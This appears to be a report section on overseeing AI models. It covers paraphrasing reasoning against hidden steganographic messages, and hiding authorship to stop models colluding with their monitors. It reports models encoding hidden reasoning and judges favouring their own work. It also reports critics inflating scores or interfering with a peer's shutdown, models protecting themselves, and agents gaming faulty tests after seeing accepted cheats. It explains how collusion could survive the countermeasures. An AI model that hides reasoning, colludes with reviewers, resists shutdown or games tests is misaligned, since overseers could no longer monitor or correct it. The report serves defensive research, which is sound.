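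The one exception was a task whose answer contained many arbitrary choices. GPT-5.5 used hidden reasoning to get 92% of the hidden problems right, compared with 46% without written reasoning. The other eight models tested failed without training. After about 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model encoded the values with 100% accuracy. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model whose prompt described a hiding method learned to reason this way even when the reward depended only on its final answer. Schulz and colleagues point out that real agents' records also contain many arbitrary choices.

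The study measured what models can learn when researchers deliberately teach them, so it doesn't show how likely they are to learn it by accident. It may still underestimate what the most advanced models can learn, because the researchers could only afford to train smaller ones, and in each kind of test only the more capable model succeeded.

Paraphrasing limits how much hidden information a text can carry, so it works best against long hidden calculations, which models mostly can't do yet. It is less reliable against short signals, which models learn easily.

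### Rewriting during training

A developer can use the paraphraser during reinforcement learning, so that the model always continues from a rewritten version of its own reasoning. If the paraphraser works, hiding information in the wording doesn't increase the model's reward, because the paraphraser removes that information before the model can use it. The model also gets used to reading rewritten text.

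However, training then rewards anything that does get through. Roger and Greenblatt's limit assumes that the developer finishes training the model and then trains a paraphraser to clean up its text. A model that has trained with the paraphraser for millions of episodes may have adapted to it, so a capacity measured before that training may no longer apply. The scorer in Frankel and Kartik's model has the same problem when it relies on data from before the gaming began.

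Rewriting inside training doesn't require anyone to score the reasoning, so a developer can still keep the chain of thought out of the reward.

A developer could change the paraphraser from time to time, or sample its wording at random, so the model has no fixed target. It would also help to repeat the capacity measurement during training, with new hidden strings, instead of relying on one result from the start.

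### Rewriting only at deployment

If developers add the paraphraser only after training, the model has had no chance to adapt to it. But the model also hasn't learned to work with the paraphraser, and the unfamiliar text may distract it.

In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger (2025) reports exploratory tests in which asking a Claude model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 7%. A drop in accuracy under paraphrasing therefore doesn't show that the model was relying on hidden content.

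A reader of the post suggested training Claude to cope with constant rewriting. Roger worried that a model trained on paraphrased text could learn a version of the hidden code that survives paraphrasing. He preferred to train the model on reasoning split into blocks but not reworded, then introduce the paraphraser. This would separate the effect of the new format from that of the new wording.

Paraphrasing is simpler for messages between models, because the receiving model doesn't need its own earlier phrasing. Paraphrasing can also disguise who wrote a message.

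### Rewriting as a test

Developers can also use a paraphraser to test whether a model relies on hidden content, without putting the paraphraser into the finished system. Roger's method, *paraphrase-and-distil*, trains one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrased version. If the original model relied on content hidden in the wording, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse.

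Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct solutions to math problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then trained two copies of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model, one to reason in the original style and the other in the paraphrased style. At test time, both wrote their own reasoning without a paraphraser, and their accuracy was very similar.

A smaller base model performed poorly when trained on empty reasoning, and also when trained to count to 3,000 before answering. The reasoning therefore helped because of something that paraphrasing preserved, and not just because writing more text allows extra computation.

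In a comment on the post, Roger estimated how much hidden content the small difference in accuracy could conceal. If the model trained on paraphrases is *g* percentage points less accurate, and paraphrasing destroyed at least a fraction *d* of the hidden content's benefit, then that benefit is at most

$$h = \frac{g}{d}$$

Roger assumed that *d* was at least 20%, which gave an upper limit of about 7 percentage points, compared with a benefit of more than 50 points from reasoning as a whole. He said that a gap of about 5 points would worry him a lot. By the same arithmetic, the upper limit would then be 25 points. The estimate is rough, partly because a small amount of visible reasoning might account for most of the improvement.

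Anthropic ran the test on Claude Opus 4.6 with 11,000 mathematics transcripts and a new paraphraser, which copied large chunks of text less often than Roger's had. It also ran the test on Claude Mythos Preview with 9,000 transcripts. In both cases, the two copies performed very similarly. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information these models use in their mathematical reasoning.

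Both tests used an earlier version of the model because repeating them on the final one would have been expensive. The earlier version had already completed most of its reinforcement learning, and Anthropic expects hidden reasoning to emerge gradually if it emerges at all. The tests also left out transcripts in which the model used tools, so they provide little evidence about agents, whose work involves more arbitrary choices.

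A model can also pass this test while leaving things out of its reasoning, and paraphrasing can't restore what the model never wrote down. In a sabotage exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned its secret task in its reasoning 26% of the time, down from 74% for Opus 4.5.

### When finding no difference proves little

Roger's estimate depends on *d*, the share of the hidden benefit that paraphrasing destroys. If *d* is close to zero, the measured gap puts no useful upper limit on that benefit.

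Anwar and colleagues object that similar scores under paraphrase-and-distil don't prove there was no hidden content. The paraphraser may have left the content intact, and both copies may have learned to use it. It's also possible that neither copy learned the code from a few thousand examples, even though the original model relied on it.

A difference is also ambiguous, because the paraphraser may have dropped legitimate reasoning steps, or its style may be harder for the base model to learn. Roger acknowledged several of these problems and tried to reduce them. He instructed the paraphraser to use common formatting, and he removed about 10% of the examples because paraphrasing had changed their length by more than a quarter.

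The researchers tested whether hidden information survives paraphrasing by training models to hide it in summaries of loan applications and then paraphrasing the summaries. They adapted the task from MONA's loan experiment. They found that some hidden channels survive ordinary paraphrasing. Their gentler paraphraser, whose instructions were based on Roger's, often kept more than half of the original two-word sequences.

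A developer could make the test more informative by planting known messages in a sample of reasoning and measuring how many survive paraphrasing. If the paraphraser fails to remove them, similar scores in the main test mean little. If it removes them all, it probably removes other messages of the same kinds, but a model might use a kind that the developer didn't think of.

### Measuring hidden information by its use

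Simmons's prisoners hide their plan because they want to escape, so a warden could also learn from what a prisoner does after reading a letter. Anwar and colleagues use this idea to measure steganography without first deciding what normal text looks like. They compare a *receiver*, which may know the code, with a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it.

Both try a task with and without the suspect text *Z*. Let *U* be the best score that each can achieve, such as its accuracy. The value of the text to the receiver is

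$$I_{\mathrm{rec}} = U_{\mathrm{rec}}(\text{with } Z) - U_{\mathrm{rec}}(\text{without } Z)$$

and *I*<sub>sen</sub> is the same quantity for the sentinel. The *steganographic gap* and its normalised version are

$$\Delta = I_{\mathrm{rec}} - I_{\mathrm{sen}}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\mathrm{sen}}}{I_{\mathrm{rec}}}$$

Suppose both models get 40% of answers right without the text. With it, the receiver gets 90% and the sentinel 50%. The text raises the receiver's accuracy by 50 points and the sentinel's by 10, so the gap is 40 points. That is 80% of the receiver's gain, so the normalised gap is 0.8.

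In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to reason in a private code. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel didn't know the code and about zero when the sentinel was a copy of the model. The gap shrank when the sentinel had more time to think, because it began to work out the code.

This measure depends on how useful the hidden information is, whereas Roger and Greenblatt's capacity depends on the number of bits. A one-bit signal can produce a large gap if it determines the right decision, while hundreds of irrelevant bits may produce none. This suits safety work, where a short signal may matter more than a long hidden text.

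The auditor has to choose a task on which the hidden information would help, and know the right answers. In one test, encoding the reasoning barely affected the sentinel's ability to solve the original problem from it, but made the sentinel much worse at spotting remarks about being evaluated, so an auditor who checked only the first task would have missed the encoding.

The measure also can't distinguish a deliberate code from text that the sentinel is too weak to understand, though comparing several sentinels helps. It may miss a real message if the receiver deliberately performs badly or acts on the information only after the test is over.

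Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to train a paraphraser, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalising it for changing the receiver's answer. An ordinary paraphraser can close the gap by destroying the hidden information, but this one had to make the information readable to the sentinel. The trained paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap on a simple task about tracking coin flips. Translating a hidden message would help a monitor more than deleting it, because the translation shows what the model was hiding. This approach reverses Roger and Greenblatt's assumption, since the paraphraser has to learn to interpret the code.

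### What rewriting costs

Roger and Greenblatt estimated that using GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4's output would add only about 5% to the price. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4, so paraphrasing would make each answer take about 50% longer. These figures use prices and speeds from October 2023, but the distinction between price and delay still matters for an agent that has to wait for a rewrite before every step.

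How much paraphrasing affects quality depends on the task. It barely affected the mathematics answers, but scores on a varied set of open-ended questions fell by 8%. A poem may lose its value when the words change. A small rewrite can break a program, and a weak paraphraser may lack the skill to avoid such changes.

Paraphrasing can also change the evidence an overseer relies on. In one of Roger's published examples, Claude correctly calculated a trigonometric value as −2 and then paused to double-check. The paraphrase replaced the pause with "This is wrong." A person reading the paraphrase would think the model had rejected the answer, when it had only decided to check the answer.

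Stronger rewriting makes such errors more common. When Anwar and colleagues told a paraphraser to remove every possible trace of a hidden message, it distorted the content of 16% of the loan summaries they checked, compared with 3% for the gentler paraphraser. The stronger paraphraser replaced exact sums with vague descriptions and, in one case, changed annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones.

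These changes affected decisions even when the summaries contained nothing hidden. After the stronger rewriting, a model rejected 59% of the applications it should have, down from 67%, and accepted 74% of those it should have, up from 71%. Its average accuracy fell by only 3 points, but its errors shifted further toward accepting applications it should have rejected, because the paraphraser had blurred some of the bad news, such as high expenses.

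A developer can avoid some of this damage by keeping the original text alongside the paraphrase. The model that continues the reasoning gets the paraphrase, which limits its ability to pass hidden messages to itself. The monitor can read the original, which preserves exact figures and signs of hesitation, unless the developer suspects that a hidden message may be meant for the monitor.

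## Hiding authorship and context to prevent collusion between models

A monitor might be lenient toward an agent even if the agent sends it no hidden message. Suppose the agent that deletes code branches and the reviewer that checks its commands are copies of one model. The reviewer might recognise the other copy's work and approve a deletion that it would have refused from a different model. Developers can try to prevent this by hiding who wrote the work and limiting what the reviewer learns about the author's past and other reviewers' decisions.

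### What collusion needs

For an overseer to collude with another model, it needs:

- a way to recognise its partner;
- a reason to favour that partner, such as a shared goal or a favour owed;
- a way to coordinate, which could be a channel for messages or just a shared expectation about what the other will do.

Each restriction weakens some of these conditions and leaves others in place.

| Restriction | What it weakens | How collusion could survive |
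|---|---|---|
| Removing names and metadata | Recognition | Style and opinions can reveal the author |
| Rewriting the style | Recognition, and messages hidden in the wording | The content still shows what the author believes |
| Separating memories | Loyalty from earlier work, and earlier plans | Training may have given both models the same goal |
| Giving reviewers different fragments | Agreement on what to overlook | Each reviewer may be lenient by habit |
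| Hiding earlier verdicts | Coordination between reviewers | Identical models may reach the same verdict anyway |

A simple calculation illustrates why recognition matters. Suppose an agent gains *G* if a reviewer lets a harmful action through and loses *L* if the reviewer reports it. If the agent thinks the reviewer will cooperate with probability *p*, the attempt pays only when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

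If *L* is nine times *G*, the agent has to be more than 90% sure that its reviewer will collude before collusion is worth attempting. Drawing anonymous reviewers from a mixed pool could lower that probability, *p*, well below 90%. But if every reviewer in the pool is a copy of the agent, hiding their names doesn't change *p*.

### Supervisors who cover for the people they supervise

Economists studied this problem in human organisations first. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986), Tirole added a supervisor to the usual pair of principal and agent. In his example, a worker makes parts whose quality the principal can't see directly, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty.

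If the principal can see every payment, a fixed wage gives the engineer no reason to lie, so the principal can safely base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two can share the extra pay that a clean report brings, so the engineer under-reports the faults. In this extreme case the reports become worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer.

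Tirole expected most hidden rewards to be favours rather than money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French state organisations usually sided with their workers. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added a bargain in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. An AI reviewer that skims another model's work would have a similar effect, and an auditor might find no false statement in its verdicts.

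Tirole's analysis suggests two remedies. If the principal can observe an outcome that depends on quality, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that outcome. The principal can also keep relationships short, because people who expect to work together for years can more easily enforce an exchange of favours. Tirole thought this helped explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

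Clearing a reviewer model's memory between cases, like rotating civil servants between posts, prevents collusion based on favors from earlier cases. It does not prevent collusion between two copies of a model that already have the same goal, because they can cooperate without exchanging favors.

### Whether large groups of advanced systems would collude

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers can readily avoid collusion among superintelligent systems that answer questions and have no goals of their own. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested system, and argues that collusion gets harder to establish as the systems become more numerous and diverse.

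Suppose 20 reviewers check the same plan, and each has a 90% chance of joining a conspiracy. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 join is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. Each reviewer also has a reason to report the others first if the developer retires every system it catches lying.

Critics reply that the decisions wouldn't be independent. Very capable systems might predict one another's reasoning well enough to cooperate with exactly those that would cooperate in return, without communicating. If the 20 decisions are perfectly correlated, the chance of a conspiracy is still 90%. Critics also say that systems much smarter than their designers may find strategies the designers never considered.

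Drexler's side answers that such a general worry shouldn't rule out a promising approach unless someone comes closer to proving it. Some people who accept his case for large, carefully designed groups of systems still expect two very capable systems to collude when they face only each other, as in a debate.

Adding reviewers therefore helps only to the extent that their decisions are independent. Nobody can yet measure that independence for the systems Drexler had in mind, but researchers have measured whether current models recognise and favour their own work.

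### Judges that prefer their own answers

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, with neither labelled. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. All three models chose their own summaries disproportionately often.

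To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Both passed 90% accuracy after 500 examples, and versions that recognised their own text better also preferred it more strongly. In another test, they added authorship labels that were sometimes false. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other dataset, or for Llama 2.

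The label test supports removing names. Panickssery and colleagues also suggested disguising the text itself, but didn't test it.

A judge may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate in this sense. Some of it was still harmful, because judges also favoured their own answers when those answers were wrong. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they favoured their own answers more.

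Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested blinding. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, then judged unlabelled pairs of answers in which one was their own and exactly one was correct. Another model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The table shows results for four of the nine judges, with accuracy measured on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong.

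| Judge | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, two words changed | Self-recognition, original text | Self-recognition, two words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Accuracy rose by 3 to 7 points, but three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Self-recognition barely fell, so it isn't clear that hiding the author caused the whole improvement. Mistral's results fit that explanation especially poorly, because it nearly always failed to recognise its own answers and still preferred them.

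The synonyms probably didn't work by making the answers worse. Human raters saw no difference in quality across 500 examples, and judges reacted much less to the same changes when neither answer was their own. Accuracy over all pairs, including those where the judge was right, rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

Mahbub and Feng then tried a more thorough disguise, in which the judge rewrote its rival's answer so that both answers had the same style. This increased both self-recognition and harmful self-preference, apparently because a judge that could no longer go by style chose the answer it agreed with. Removing agreement as a cue would mean hiding the content that the judge is supposed to assess.

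### How much of it is favouritism

A judge that got a question wrong may also struggle to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated this from favouritism by swapping in another model's wrong answer. Let *s*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the judge picks answer *a* over answer *b*. The excess preference for its own work is

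$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer},\ \text{better answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer},\ \text{better answer})$$

On one set of exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 52.8%, only 10.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, just 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control based on other models' wrong answers.

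In the rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' summary task, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose an inferior summary of its own than one by another model. But Llama 3.3 70B still showed an excess of 23.3 points on the exam questions, and larger models tended to keep more of their favouritism than small ones.

Anonymity can remove at most this excess. To remove the rest, a developer needs a judge that is better at the task or makes different mistakes from the author.

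### Judging an action in the same conversation

Many coding agents review their own work, often because a follow-up question is simple to set up and cheaper to run than a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the verdict by asking ten models to rate actions such as code changes and emails. Each model saw the same action either in a new conversation, as material from the user, or in the conversation where it appeared as the model's own earlier output.

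Models rated an action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change made by following a planted malicious instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 in the original one.

The bias was strongest for bad work. For code, a correct change received a higher rating than an incorrect one 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% when the model rated its code in the next turn, and 89% when it did so in the same turn. Giving the model more room to reason had no consistent effect.

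Simply telling a model "you wrote this" typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of 10. Deleting the author's name would therefore do little here, but moving the action into a new conversation avoids the problem. Unlike most such restrictions, this one takes almost no useful information away from the reviewer, because the developer can copy any evidence the reviewer needs into the new conversation.

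Developers could easily miss the bias. When the researchers presented another model's code as the monitor's own, the accuracy figure stayed at 99%. A standard test set of code from other sources would therefore overstate how well the monitor works in use.

Khullar and colleagues point out that the results look like collusion even though these models are very unlikely to be scheming. A monitor's leniency toward its own work is therefore weak evidence of scheming.

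### Loyalty to a colleague

An overseer may also favour a model because of their past relationship. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes a replication, on five models, of experiments by Potter and colleagues (2026). A critic assesses another agent, which will be shut down if its score is low. The critic can read a record of how well the two have worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

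Critics sometimes inflated the score or interfered with the shutdown. They favoured the other agent whatever the record showed, and more so when it showed a good relationship. The samples were large enough to confirm the direction of this effect but not its size. Critics protected human employees who faced dismissal about as much as they protected AI agents, so the behaviour doesn't look like loyalty among AIs.

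These results suggest that hiding the shared history would reduce the favouritism without ending it, but the replication didn't test this remedy. A developer could also hide from the critic what happens to an agent that fails, since a critic that hasn't been told about the shutdown has less reason to prevent it.

Merely mentioning another agent can also change a model's behaviour. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Rundong Yang had models evaluate themselves when failure meant shutdown. Adding a peer to the scenario raised GPT-4o's rate of self-protection from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Developers can leave irrelevant peers out of a prompt, but a model reviewing another agent's work will usually realise that the other agent exists.

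### Seeing that a teammate got away with it

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on what happens when agents can see each other's graded work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks aimed at the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

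Agents working alone rarely cheated (7% for the main model). In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, which the software labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then removed parts of the record. The last two rows of the table come from a separate experiment, so comparisons with the other rows are rough.

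| What agents saw alongside a teammate's cheat | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| "Accepted" label, and a sentence explaining acceptance | 81 of 84 |
| The sentence but no label | 74 of 84 |
| The label but no sentence | 68 of 84 |
| Neither | 54 of 84 |
| Neither, but a warning from an honest teammate | 18 of 84 |

Hiding the verdict therefore helped only a little as long as the cheat itself stayed visible, because agents could copy a working method with or without permission. Even when an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Vaid leaves to future work whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

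Hiding who wrote the cheat had no clear benefit. A working cheat with no author's name raised cheating among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and naming an accepted teammate as its author made no difference.

Separating agents' memories looked more promising. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

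The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Letting reviewers see each other's verdicts

The label experiments show that agents can treat an earlier acceptance as permission, and a reviewer that reads "approved" above a command could respond similarly. But Vaid's agents were writing programs, so the 94% figure doesn't show that reviewers copy one another's approvals. It also isn't evidence of collusion in the strict sense, because the agents had no agreement and gained nothing from a teammate's success.

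Copied verdicts would be costly. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same action 0.8% of the time. If the other two each copy the first verdict half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, the figure becomes

$$0.2 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2)^2 = 0.072$$

That is 7.2%, nine times as many misses. Hiding the verdicts prevents copying, but it can't make the errors independent if the reviewers are the same model with the same blind spots.

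Verdicts can also carry useful warnings, as the last row of Vaid's table shows. Timing mattered in those experiments. In a direct comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so when the record already showed it as accepted. As a compromise, each reviewer could record a verdict alone and then read the others' objections but not their approvals. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI reviewers.

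### What anonymity costs

Redaction that works now may stop working later. Panickssery and colleagues needed only 500 examples to teach models to recognise their own text, so a reviewer could learn the same skill during training if recognising an author happened to raise its reward. Paraphrasing the text makes this harder, but it also damages some of the evidence the reviewer needs.

Identical models can also coordinate without names or messages. If two copies receive the same record, each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. Giving them different parts of the record weakens that expectation but can also hide the harm. If one reviewer sees only the request to clean up old branches and another sees only the deletion command, neither can find the problem by comparing the two.

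However, a reviewer isn't always lenient toward agents that run on the same model. The reviewer that rejected 171 of Vaid's 172 cheats was the same model as the agents it reviewed. A reviewer from a different developer would still be a sensible precaution, unless the only alternatives are much worse at the task.

Anonymity also removes track records. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) limits the influence of evaluators that may submit dishonest scores, partly through trust weights. This approach is related to reputation systems, which build trust scores from past behaviour and so need to know which scores came from the same evaluator.

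Catching a repeat offender also requires knowing which actions came from the same agent. Suppose 1% of ordinary actions look mildly suspicious, and one agent produces five such actions in 100. Each could be innocent, but an ordinary agent would produce five or more only about 0.3% of the time. A reviewer can't notice this pattern if each action appears under a new name.

A developer can log each agent's identity but withhold it from the reviewer, which receives every case under a new random label. A separate program can then count the flags for each agent and alert a person. This alert would come only after several suspicious actions, whereas a reviewer with access to the agent's history might have refused one of the later ones.
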